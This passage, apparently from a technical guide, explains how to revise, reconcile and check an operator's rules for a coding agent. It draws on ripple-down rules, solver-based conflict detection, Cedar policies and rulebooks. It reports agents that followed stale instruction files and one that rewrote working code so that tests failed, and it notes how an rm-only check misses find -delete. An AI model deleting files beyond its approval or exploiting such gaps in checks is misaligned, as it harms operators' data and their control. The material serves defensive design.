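The message about the cache could also mean that the operator intended reading B or E from the start, since both always allowed the agent to empty the cache. In that case, D needs replacing. But if the software switched to B because of this message, the agent could delete the customer exports without asking. Adding an exception to D is safer because the rest of D stays the same. If the operator keeps adding exceptions, such as for old logs or temporary files, D was probably the wrong rule.

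### Tracing a complaint to its cause

Before revising a rule, somebody should check whether the rule caused the problem. If the harness prompts for approval when the agent runs `grep` to search a log for the text "rm -rf", the mistake is in the function that recognizes deletions, so rule D doesn't need an exception for `grep`.

Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, described TEIRESIAS, a program that guided experts through this kind of search. It worked with MYCIN, which used if-then rules to work out which bacteria were probably causing an infection and to recommend antibiotics. In the demonstration, MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other bacteria were missing. The session continued like this:

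1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. One of the rule's conditions was that the organism's category was unknown. The expert replied that the rule was correct, but that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category.
2. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established the category, and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert thought both rules were correct and had rightly not applied, so a rule had to be missing.
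3. The expert typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS turned it into code and translated the code back into English, and the expert corrected several mistakes in the result.
4. TEIRESIAS suggested another condition, about where the organism had entered the body, because similar rules usually had one. The expert accepted it.
5. The expert wrote down why the rule was necessary. TEIRESIAS stored this reason with the author's name, the date and the patient's case.
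6. TEIRESIAS ran MYCIN on the same patient again, and all three errors were gone.

One rule corrected three errors by letting MYCIN work out the category. Rule 184 then no longer applied, which removed *Pseudomonas*, and another rule used the category to identify the two missing bacteria. Adding an exception to Rule 184 would have removed *Pseudomonas* without identifying the missing two.

Davis had created the fault by deleting a single rule, so the demonstration was easier than most real cases. TEIRESIAS also tested the new rule only on the patient whose case had prompted it, although a rule that corrects one patient's diagnosis could make another's wrong. Davis considered the effect on the rest of MYCIN's rules only briefly and called it a difficult problem.

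MYCIN's experts occasionally came across an old rule that seemed to make little sense, and the stored reason explained why somebody had added it.

### Ripple-down rules

Ripple-down rules keep the earlier cases to address the problem Davis left open. In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton describes the aim as changing a system while people are using it, without making it worse at what it already does. Changes should also stay quick as the system grows.

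The Ripple Down Rules method came out of researchers' trouble maintaining Garvan ES1, an early medical program. In the review *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, Richards (2009) explains that experts justify a conclusion rather than describe how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context. For example, someone explaining why an animal is a toad will mention different features depending on whether the alternative is a frog or a leopard. A new rule should therefore apply only in the context in which the expert gave it.

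In the basic version, the software and the expert proceed as follows:

1. The software starts with a default conclusion and looks for an exception that applies to the case. If it finds one, it looks for exceptions to that exception, and so on. The last rule that applies gives the conclusion.
2. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert supplies the right one.
3. The software retrieves the case that originally prompted the faulty rule, which is called the rule's cornerstone case, and lists how the new case differs from it.
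4. The expert chooses one or more of these differences as the condition for a new rule.
5. The software attaches the new rule to the faulty one as an exception, and stores the new case as its cornerstone case.

In Richards's example, the software has the rule "if it croaks, it is a frog", with a frog as the cornerstone case. A later case is a toad, which also croaks. The expert can choose the toad's short back legs to distinguish it from the frog. The stored frog doesn't have them, so the new rules still classify it as a frog. In the method's pure form, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

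An agent's action may fall under several rules at once, for instance one about deleting files and another about working hours. Kang, Preston and Compton extended the method to cases with several independent conclusions in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. A new rule may then apply to many stored cases, so the expert keeps adding conditions until it no longer covers any that should have a different conclusion. If the expert builds the rules one subject at a time, the software also prompts the expert to check whether the new conclusion is right for each stored case the rule covers.

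This version also has "stopping rules", which cancel a wrong conclusion without adding a new one. A stopping rule retracts its parent rule only in cases that meet the stopping rule's conditions.

For an operator's rules, the requirement comes to this:

`T′(k) = T(k) for every stored case k, unless the operator agrees to the change`

T(k) and T′(k) are the verdicts on case k before and after the revision. The requirement covers only stored cases, so a revision can still change the verdict on an action that nobody has judged.

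### An exception for the cache

Written as ripple-down rules, D starts out like this:

```
0. Allow the action.
   1. Except if it deletes files: ask.
      Cornerstone case: rm -rf /srv/app/cache /srv/app/uploads
```

The new case is `rm -rf /srv/app/cache`. Rule 1 makes the harness ask, but the operator wants it to allow the command. The obvious exception, "if it deletes the cache", would also let the original command run without asking, because that command deleted the cache along with the uploads.

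Comparing the new case with the cornerstone case prevents this mistake. Both commands delete the cache, so "it deletes the cache" isn't on the list of differences. Other conditions are on the list, but they aren't equally good:

| Condition for the exception | Original command | Delete only the cache | Delete only the uploads | Delete the customer exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes the cache | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask |
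| It names only one folder | Ask | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| It doesn't delete the uploads | Ask | Allow | Ask | Allow |
| It deletes nothing outside the cache | Ask | Allow | Ask | Ask |

Only the last condition gives the verdicts this operator wants. The two above it also pass the test, because the original command is the only stored case and the harness still asks about it under both. Rejecting them requires more cases, which can come from the operator's answers to earlier questions, such as the answer that the agent must not delete the exports without asking. The harness should store those answers as cornerstone cases too, instead of adding cases only after accidents.

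With the last condition, the rules become:

```
0. Allow the action.
   1. Except if it deletes files: ask.
      Cornerstone case: rm -rf /srv/app/cache /srv/app/uploads
      2. Except if it deletes nothing outside /srv/app/cache: allow.
         Cornerstone case: rm -rf /srv/app/cache
```

Now suppose an update makes the application keep customers' half-finished uploads in `/srv/app/cache/incoming`. The agent empties the cache as usual, and the operator objects. Rule 2 needs an exception for the new folder, but the command is `rm -rf /srv/app/cache`, the same as in the cornerstone case. If the software has stored only the text of each command, it will find no difference between the two cases and can't offer the operator a condition for the exception. If it has also stored a list of the files each command deleted, the new folder will appear in the list of differences.

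### What made the method work in pathology laboratories

The largest body of data comes from a private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia. Its pathologists used ripple-down rules to add comments to patients' test reports, such as a suggestion to increase a dose. According to UNSW's slide set *Ripple Down Rules*, seven of the practice's rule bases interpreted 6,302,456 cases. The pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, or 77 seconds per rule. That is about one new rule for every 380 cases.

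*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a rule base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, even as the rule base grew. Adding a rule is quick because a pathologist who wants one has already noticed the feature in the data that calls for it and only has to select it.

These figures come from people close to the method, and Compton owns a small share of the company that sells the software. The figures are also better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The slides give an error rate of 0.2%, with a question mark beside the word "error".

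Pathology suited the method because its data were limited and well defined. The first PEIRS system, which a Sydney hospital used from 1991 to 1995, handled reports that normally contained at most 20 results, from a list of up to 200 substances. Specialists had defined these attributes in advance, so the software could always list the differences between two reports. An agent's actions have no fixed list of attributes, and the relevant one may be the files in a folder, the existence of a backup, or something that nobody has thought to record.

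Newer versions loosen this restriction. *Implementing Knowledge Representation and Reasoning with Object Oriented Design* describes a 2026 version in which a case can be any Python object and a condition can be any Python code. This lets an expert use a feature that nobody planned for, but the expert has to think of it. The UNSW slides list choosing suitable concepts as an unsolved problem, because with the wrong ones people need more time and many more rules. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the human expert with software. Most of their simulated experts produced rules with error rates comparable to those of a standard machine-learning method. The exception was one that chose its conditions at random. A language model that picks a plausible but irrelevant difference would cause the same problem.

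PEIRS also had a single author, a pathology registrar. If several people supervise an agent, their rules may conflict. Stored verdicts are a good test only while someone still agrees with them, and operators change their minds, as the developers in the EvalGen study did.

The pathology software only had to choose among conclusions, and an agent's harness similarly chooses whether to allow an action, refuse it or ask. That is not enough when the operator wants the agent to do something else instead, such as archiving the uploads, because somebody then has to specify the new action. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* speculates that a company called Erudine had this difficulty when it used the method to rebuild old software, since some of those systems needed very complex outcomes.

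The most important difference may be that some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone. Ripple-down rules improve only when somebody notices a mistake. At the Sydney hospital, a pathologist checked the comments and could correct a wrong one. An operator who notices a wrong deletion can add a rule but can't get the files back, so it is safer to start with a strict rule, as with the search for counterexamples.

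Warnings could help with unfamiliar cases. In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues had their software issue a warning if any value in a case fell outside the range seen in earlier cases that had satisfied the same rules. A harness could likewise require confirmation before the agent empties a cache a hundred times larger than any it has emptied before.

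### How instruction files grow

Most operators of coding agents have nothing like this and write their corrections into instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of such files in 1,867 public software projects. The number of instructions in the average file grew by 226% after its first version. The median file ended up with 39 instructions.

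People rarely remove instructions one at a time. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file. The files then grew again. In 52 files that Chakrabarti examined around their first rewrite, the number of instructions rose by 2.8% per commit (a saved set of changes) before the rewrite and by 4.8% after it.

Two other studies support this. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, counted changes to the headings in 448 files. Additions outnumbered deletions in all 16 subject categories, and by about four to one overall. Headings about what the agent should and shouldn't do had 685 additions and 145 deletions. But 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change, so many of them hardly grew during the period.

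Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, collected 7,310 rules from 83 projects whose developers used code editors with built-in AI. They worked out the reasons for 504 changes. Only 32 of these corrected something the AI had done wrong, though 77.78% of the 99 developers they surveyed gave such corrections as a reason for changing rules. Developers added a new rule in 22 of the 32 cases (68.75%), edited an existing rule in seven, and deleted a rule in three.

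New and updated rules seem to help. Cai and colleagues checked how well projects' code and other files followed each rule before and after 160 rule changes. Compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13% on average, although it had slipped to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits after the change. The study had no control group, and developers may well have fixed the code in the same commit in which they changed the rule.

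Ripple-down rules never shrink either, so growth alone doesn't explain the problem. Ordinary code goes through those rules one by one and considers an exception only when its parent rule applies, whereas a model receives every line of an instruction file at once. Models also follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions increases, and the file may not show that "you don't need to ask about the cache" is an exception to a particular rule rather than general permission.

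Old lines in an instruction file can also become false. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "Use print() for progress messages", which is worded as a command but describes how the code looked when somebody wrote it. After the code changes, the agent still receives the line as a command. Claude Code even introduces the file by stating that the instructions in it override any default behavior.

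Chakrabarti thinks people keep instructions because they forget why they added them and then don't dare to delete them. Removing one line as an experiment may not show whether it is needed, because another line may cover the same need until somebody deletes that one too. A complete test of n instructions would have to try up to 2ⁿ combinations. People become less likely to delete an instruction as it gets older, whereas they should become more likely to if outdated requirements were the main reason for deletions. From the rate at which deletions decline with age, Chakrabarti estimates that people would never individually delete 74.5% of instructions, though this evidence is only correlational.

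Software can avoid the growth by rewriting all the rules together. After corrections, *RuleChef* (2026) has a language model revise the whole set of rules, with instructions to keep those that work well, fix or replace the others, and avoid redundancy. This gives up the protection of leaving old rules alone. The software can restore some of that protection by running the new set on every stored cornerstone case and showing the operator any changed verdict. This works only for rules with a check. Guidance in a text file gives no verdicts to compare, so somebody would have to run the agent on each case.

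### Writing the reason beside each rule

Chakrabarti then tested whether recording the reasons would stop the growth. The experiment used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three sentences. One model, the maintainer, received a vague description of the task and built up a prompt from equally vague reports of failures. A second model did the task using that prompt. In one condition, the maintainer could write a comment beside each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, a guess at the cause, and how well the instruction had worked since. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the model doing the task could not.

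After 51 rounds, prompts without comments were 211.3% larger than the benchmark's own set of instructions, while prompts with comments were 1.4% larger. Both kinds of prompt met 44.0% of the hidden requirements.

A shorter test with 64 tasks checked whether the content of the comments mattered. Without comments, prompts ended up 56.0% larger than the smallest adequate size, compared with 12.7% larger with comments. When maintainers wrote comments but could not read them later, more than half of the improvement disappeared. When they read comments from unrelated tasks, they cut the prompts just as much but met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. Maintainers seem to delete more when they have any comments to read, but seem to need relevant ones to help them delete the right things.

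These prompts were much smaller than a typical instruction file, which has 39 instructions. In the shorter test, the benchmark's own sets averaged 2.2. Even the prompts with comments met only about half as many requirements as the benchmark's own instructions, which met 85.6%.

A small test on real files is closer to the operator's situation. Only 0.9% of the instructions in the projects had a recorded reason, so Chakrabarti had a model reconstruct the reasons from each project's history. Another model then pruned the files, and two AI judges scored how well an agent followed the instructions relevant to its tasks:

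| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The model with access to reasons deleted nearly three times as much as the model without them, and the agent followed more of the relevant instructions. The test covered only 11 cases, and reconstructed reasons may be wrong.

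For an operator's rules, the reason and the cornerstone case serve different purposes. "The uploads have no backup" explains why D exists and suggests when somebody could retract it. The stored command tests whether a revised rule still protects the uploads. But a recorded reason can be incomplete or go out of date, and a model may treat that as permission to delete the rule. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automatic pruning skip safety-related instructions, which would include D.

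## When rules conflict

Some weeks after losing the uploads, the operator finds old log files all over the server and writes, "Clean up your debug files before you finish, and stop asking me about it." Someone could record this as an exception to reading D, "never delete files without asking first". Suppose the software instead stores it as a separate rule, just as an instruction file gives each correction its own line. The next time the agent has a debug file to delete, D requires it to ask and the cleanup rule forbids it.

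### Three kinds of conflict

Some pairs of rules always conflict. Anybody who reads both "Empty the cache every night" and "Never delete anything from the cache" will probably notice the contradiction.

D and the cleanup rule conflict only some of the time. In a session without debug files, the agent can obey both. Requirements engineers call this a divergence, and they call the circumstances that bring it about a boundary condition. The terms come from the work of van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*. Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, state the definition formally. Given a set of goals and some facts about the world, a boundary condition has to pass three tests:

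1. Together with the facts, it makes the goals contradictory.
2. If we drop any one of the goals, the contradiction disappears.
3. It doesn't merely restate that the goals fail.

For example, a mine pump's controller must keep the pump on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the air. These goals conflict when the water is high and methane is present at the same time, which is the boundary condition. An ordinary consistency check misses this conflict because it only requires one possible run that satisfies both goals, such as a run in which the water never rises.

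For D and the cleanup rule, the boundary condition is that the agent has made a debug file and is about to finish. The contradiction also depends on the operator approving deletions only when asked. If the operator approved the deletion without being asked, the agent could delete the file without breaking either rule.

A rule can also conflict with the current task. Suppose the operator asks the agent to free 20 GB before a midnight release and then goes to bed. If the agent has to delete files to free that much, it can't finish the task without breaking D. Comparing the stored rules with each other wouldn't reveal this conflict, because the task isn't one of them.

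Some systems settle such cases by ranking instructions in a fixed order. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice agent that puts core rules first, then the user's current request, then stored preferences, and then the assistant's profile. Under this order, D would keep the agent waiting until morning if filed as a core rule, but would give way to the request if filed as a stored preference. The specification of AGENTS.md, a common format for instruction files, states that "explicit user chat prompts override everything", according to a guide by Augment Code. That suits an operator who types "delete the uploads, I have a copy", but it is riskier when the operator asks for more disk space and has forgotten about D.

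### Four ways to decide which rule wins

A harness that enforces both D and the cleanup rule needs a policy for the cases where they collide. Four common ones are that the prohibition wins, the more specific rule wins, the newer rule wins, or the rule from the higher authority wins. The first row of this table applies them to an ordinary debug log. The other rows each add a different pair of rules, and each policy gives the wrong result in one row:

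| Colliding rules | What the operator wants | Prohibition wins | More specific wins | Newer wins | Higher authority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, and the later cleanup rule | Delete | Ask | Delete | Delete | No verdict |
| The cleanup rule, and a later message: "From now on, don't delete anything. The auditors need to see it all." | Keep | Keep | Delete | Keep | No verdict |
| An old rule, "Ask before deleting a database dump you made for debugging", and the later cleanup rule | Ask | Ask | Ask | Delete | No verdict |
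| A company administrator's rule, "Delete all debug files after each session", and the operator's later message, "Keep today's debug files, I need them to find a bug" | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Delete |

In Cedar, the policy language used in the translation of D, a single matching `forbid` policy results in a denial, whatever the `permit` policies allow, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Prohibitions also override permissions in FORGE, a system that checks an agent's actions against written policies, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). If no policy allows or denies an action, FORGE applies a default chosen by whoever deploys it.

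In Cedar, writing the cleanup rule as a `permit` for deleting debug files would change nothing, because the `forbid` policy for D would still apply. The operator would keep getting the questions that the message was supposed to stop. Putting the new policy at the end of the file wouldn't help either, since AWS has proved that Cedar's decisions don't depend on policy order. Somebody has to add debug files to the `unless` clause in D itself. The operator will at least notice this policy's mistakes, as with strict rules in general.

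Following the more specific rule gives the right result for the debug log, because debug files are one kind of file. It fails in the second row because the operator's message to keep everything for the auditors is deliberately broad. The agent follows an older, narrower rule instead and deletes files that the auditors need. Sometimes neither rule is more specific. If the agent has written a debug file inside the uploads folder, reading B ("never delete the uploads folder") and the cleanup rule both cover it, but neither rule's scope contains the other's. The AGENTS.md specification avoids this problem by giving precedence to the instruction file closest to the edited file.

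People often expect a newer rule to win because the operator may have changed their mind, but the operator may also have forgotten the earlier rule. In the third row, the operator had asked for a special check on database dumps, perhaps because one takes six hours to make. The later message was about debug files, not dumps, but the agent still deletes the dump.

Ranking rules by authority can't resolve a conflict between two messages from the same operator, so it gives no answer in three of the four rows. It is useful when an administrator wants to set limits that nobody else can loosen. In the last row, however, following the administrator's rule destroys the evidence the operator needs, because the administrator didn't know about the bug. This policy would be safer if a lower authority could still make a rule stricter, for example by telling the agent to keep files that the higher authority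 wants deleted. But even that could be wrong if the administrator's rule exists to protect customers' privacy.

Authorization software offers other ways to resolve conflicts. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* lists "permit overrides", the reverse of Cedar's approach, and "first applicable", in which the first rule that applies decides the outcome.

No policy in the table works for every pair of rules, so a harness shouldn't rely on one alone for actions that it can't undo. It could instead compute the verdict under each policy and ask the operator when the verdicts differ. An operator who has just written "stop asking me" may not welcome a question like "Does this also apply to database dumps?", but it is about the rules and comes up only once. The harness can then store the answer as an exception, which settles the conflict for all later sessions. Until the operator answers, the safest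 choice for deletions is to apply the prohibition.

### Finding conflicts before deployment

A solver can find many of these conflicts before the agent runs. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, defines a conflict as a sequence of inputs for which every possible sequence of outputs breaks at least one rule. For the debug file, the input is that the agent has made the file, the operator has approved nothing, and the session is about to end. The solver then tries what the agent could do:

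- If the agent deletes the file, it breaks D.
- If it asks for approval, it breaks the part about not asking.
- If it finishes and leaves the file, it breaks the part about cleaning up.

Since every option breaks a rule, the solver reports the situation and the smallest set of rules that causes the conflict. Whoever sets up the search has to specify that the session ends, or the solver may find that the agent can satisfy all the rules by never finishing. A harness could trap the agent in such an endless session if one hook blocks the deletion, another blocks the question, and a third sends the agent back to work until the file is gone.

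One of Shashank's test cases is a request for a function that calculates the price of an online order. Two of the request's seven rules are that orders of $50 or more ship free and that adding items must never lower the total. A cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, while a cart worth $50.00 costs $50.00. The software takes the numbers that appear in the rules, tries the values on either side of them, and uses a solver to check whether any pair of prices would satisfy every rule. It finds no such pair for carts worth $49.99 and $50.00.

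Three language models wrote the function from the same request. Each identified the conflict, resolved it in its own way, and wrote at least 134 tests. Each function passed all its tests but still broke one of the rules. Over ten such tasks, Shashank's method found nine of the ten planted conflicts before any code existed. In nine tasks, all three models resolved the conflict identically, so looking for disagreement between models would have missed most of these conflicts.

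Cedar needs a different kind of search because its policies always give the harness a decision, so a conflict appears as a policy that has no effect. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that uses a solver to find such policies. The tool reports a `permit` that another `permit` already covers, a `permit` that a `forbid` cancels completely, and sets of policies that deny every request of a certain kind. The permission to delete debug files would be in the first group, since the Cedar version of D starts by allowing everything. The report would show the operator that the new correction had changed nothing.

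The tool can also compare two versions of a set of policies. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site lets people view their own photos and any public ones. A developer splits this policy into three, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool finds that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is stricter. Owners can no longer view their own private photos, because the new prohibition overrides their permission. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs that analyses of this kind are correct, provided the solver is correct. A demonstration tool built on this work found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications, and a typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

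These proofs cover only the translated policies, so a solver will miss a conflict that the translation has removed. If D's definition of "delete" covers only `rm` and the agent cleans up with `find -delete`, the solver will report that the agent can obey both rules. It will report the same if its input doesn't state that the operator approves deletions only when asked, because unprompted approval would then be a valid way to satisfy both rules. Comparing independent translations, as Shashank also does, can catch some of these errors.

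Every conflict that Shashank's method reports is real for the rules as formalized, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. Searches that use the older definition of boundary conditions more often have the opposite problem of finding too many conflicts. In *Unavoidable Boundary Conditions*, Cirelli, Alrajeh and Uchitel argue that this definition is too weak and that picking out the few relevant conflicts is still an open problem. A solver also can't determine which rule should give way. For the online shop, Shashank's software prompts the person who made the request to decide.

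A solver cannot check rules that exist only as guidance, because they have no formulas. For these rules, Anthropic offers a semantic check, the command `/doctor prompt-audit`, in which Claude looks for contradictions between instruction files and proposes edits.

### Ranking the rules

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule, and the agent still has to do something. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, dealt with this problem for the self-driving cars of a company called nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The rules also have a ranking. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y under this condition:

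`for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, some higher-ranked rule is one that y breaks more badly than x`

If the ranking is complete, this amounts to comparing outcomes on the most important rule first and using the next rule only to break ties. In one of the paper's examples, a car can't stop in time for an obstacle in its lane, so it must either hit the obstacle or swerve across a double line. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line.

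Here is how this could work on the operator's server. The disk will be full in ten minutes, and the operator isn't answering. If the disk fills up, the application will lose any files that customers upload. The numbers are invented, and the rules run from most to least important:

| Option | 1. Customer files lost | 2. Folders deleted without approval | 3. Minutes offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the operator | 40 | 0 | 0 |
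| Empty the cache | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Take the application offline | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The first rule eliminates waiting, and the second eliminates emptying the cache, so the agent takes the application offline. It would do so even if the outage lasted a week, because no amount of downtime can outweigh a single unapproved deletion. An operator who finds this absurd should rank the third rule above the second, and the agent would then empty the cache. If the operator leaves these two rules unranked, neither remaining option is better, and the agent may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage because it leaves the agent free where nobody has a preference.

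Measuring how badly an outcome breaks a rule matters as much as ranking the rules. Censi and colleagues point out that a speed limit rule that only registers whether the limit was broken isn't very useful, because a car that has to exceed the limit briefly would have no reason to slow down again. They suggest measuring how long the car was over the limit. Similarly, an agent that has to delete one folder without approval should still avoid deleting a second.

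A new rule is safe to add only at the bottom of the ranking, where it can break ties but can't reverse any earlier preference. Corrections rarely fit there, because operators usually write them to change what the agent does. Anyone who inserts a correction higher up should test the new rulebook on the stored cornerstone cases.

Rulebooks require more of an agent than the other policies do, because someone or something has to predict the outcomes. A self-driving car's planner can estimate where each possible path leads, but an agent's harness usually has only the command and may not be able to tell how many customer files would be lost if the disk filled up.

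### What to do after a breach

Some rules apply only once the agent has broken another rule. "If you delete a customer's files, tell the customer" is an example. Such rules are hard to write formally, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed with a puzzle in 1963. Adapted to the server, it consists of four statements:

1. The agent ought to leave the uploads alone.
2. It ought to be the case that if the agent leaves them alone, it does not tell customers that their files are gone.
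3. If the agent deletes the uploads, it ought to tell customers that their files are gone.
4. The agent deletes the uploads.

All four can plainly be true together. But let `O` mean "it ought to be that", `L` that the agent leaves the uploads alone, and `T` that it tells the customers their files are gone. In the standard logic of obligation, the statements become:

`O(L)`, `O(L ⇒ ¬T)`, `¬L ⇒ O(T)`, `¬L`

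The first two formulas imply `O(¬T)`, meaning the agent ought not to tell the customers, but the last two imply `O(T)`, meaning it ought to tell them. Rearranging the formulas doesn't help much. If we write the second as `L ⇒ O(¬T)`, the contradiction disappears, but the formula adds nothing because it already follows from the fact that the agent deleted the uploads. If we write the third as `O(¬L ⇒ T)`, it follows from the first.

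Ranking the outcomes avoids the contradiction. Suppose the most important rule is not to delete the uploads, and the next is not to misinform customers, either by announcing a loss that didn't happen or by concealing one that did:

| Outcome | Deletes the uploads | Misinforms customers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the uploads alone and announce nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the uploads alone and announce a loss | 0 | 1 |
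| Delete the uploads and tell the customers | 1 | 0 |
| Delete the uploads and conceal it | 1 | 1 |

The first outcome is the best of the four. After the deletion, only the last two are still possible, and telling the customers is the better of those. The agent should bring about the best outcome it can still reach, so its obligation changes once the files are gone.

A harness can enforce a simple rule for what happens after a violation without any logic of obligation, because it only has to respond to events in the trace. The rule can follow the EARS template for unwanted events: "If the agent has deleted an upload, then the harness shall block all further deletions and alert the operator." Without such a rule, the ban on deleting the uploads has no further effect once the agent has broken it. But if a model is given "if you delete a customer's files, tell the customer" as guidance, it might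 treat the deletion as acceptable as long as it sends the message. The ban should therefore remain a separate constraint.

### Stating precedence in an instruction file

When conflicting rules are only guidance, the model decides which one to follow. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user's personal rule conflicts with a project's rule, "Claude may follow either one". Older models often made this choice without mentioning it. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested six models on instructions that contained conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged the conflict in 32% of its responses when an instruction contained one or two, and in 64% when it contained five or six.

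*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026) suggests that pointing out a conflict doesn't resolve it. The experiment used 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For instance, the file might require error codes where the code raised exceptions. Each kind of disagreement also occurred in reverse, so a model's preference for one convention couldn't explain the results. Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code whenever documentation and code disagree, and to report each disagreement.

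| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

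Without the sentence, 90.1% of the two agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in almost every run but mostly followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. With the sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, neither agent rewrote existing code, and all tests passed.

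The researchers attribute this to the way models rank their inputs. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, but it presents the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text planted in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. The extra sentence is also an instruction, which would explain why it could reverse the outcome. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly because it didn't vary how the harness presented the code.

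The conflict in this experiment was between a file and the code, and nobody has shown that a sentence works equally well for two conflicting rules such as D and the cleanup rule. Still, the models evidently detected the disagreement and lacked only a statement of which source to follow. For D, an operator could write, "The rule about debug files takes precedence over the rule about asking, except for database dumps." This one line doesn't require the operator to find every conflict in advance.

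A stated precedence can also be wrong. The code was the right source in all 40 projects because the researchers designed them that way. If a team had just written a new convention into the file, an agent following the same sentence would keep using the old one, though the researchers didn't test that case. Even with the sentence, 8.6% of choices didn't follow the code. That may be tolerable for the style of a log message, but for deletions the harness should apply the precedence itself.

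## A complete system and what its tests show

Interpreting, storing, checking and revising a correction are separate jobs, and a mistake in any of them can leave the agent behaving as before. TellOnce, a system by Zhou and colleagues, does all four for coding agents, so its tests can measure whether a correction changes what an agent does in later tasks. They released it as TRACE in June 2026, then renamed it in October and replaced much of the design and most of the experiments, so TRACE and TellOnce are in effect two systems.

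### From a message to a stored rule

The operator who kept finding old log files wrote, "Clean up your debug files before you finish, and stop asking me about it." Suppose the rule library already contains reading D, "never delete files without asking first". TellOnce would process the message in three steps:

1. A language model reads the message on its own and decides whether it might contain something to learn. "Thanks, now restart the server" should go no further.
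2. A second model call receives the message and roughly the last 10,000 characters of the session. It lists what the operator rejected, what the operator wanted to keep, and which requirements might apply again, with exact quotations from the operator. If the message is still unclear, the software can add up to five excerpts from earlier in the session, also word for word.
3. A third call compares the result with the stored rules. It can keep, revise or replace a rule, split the message into several rules, add a new one, or defer or reject the requirement. Here it should add a rule about cleaning up and exempt the agent's own debug files from D, so that the two rules don't conflict.

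Quoting "Never do that again" exactly doesn't supply what it leaves out. TellOnce keeps a rule inactive while its meaning is ambiguous, so it neither shows the rule to the agent nor checks it. None of the model calls that Zhou and colleagues list is for asking the operator what a correction meant. The correction about the customers' uploads could therefore have no effect until the operator said more.

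Zhou and colleagues tested the interpretation separately on 192 instructions, wording each of 24 behaviors in eight ways. With the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, the system rejected all 48 instructions that concerned only the current task and deferred all 24 that left out when the rule should apply. It admitted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions. Two judges agreed that the behavior, scope and conditions were right for 105 of those 120, or 87.5%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the system deferred only 18 of the 24 incomplete instructions. Real messages are probably harder to interpret, because the researchers wrote each wording to have a definite right answer.

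Updating the library was harder to test, and the researchers had only 16 real cases. TellOnce chose the right kind of update in 15 of them, and in 13 it also chose the right existing rule. Most errors came from corrections that could have referred to any of several related rules, such as a message about debug files when the library already has rules about deletion.

### From a rule to a check

Each stored rule ends up in one of four states:

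| Outcome | When TellOnce chooses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | Ordinary code can test the condition | "Save every report in the reports folder" |
| Semantic check | The test depends on meaning | "Keep comments that explain why a workaround is needed" |
| Guidance only | The rule is clear, but no check passes validation | "Consider a simpler design before you start coding" |
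| Inactive | The meaning is still ambiguous | "Never do that again", with nothing in the session to explain "that" |

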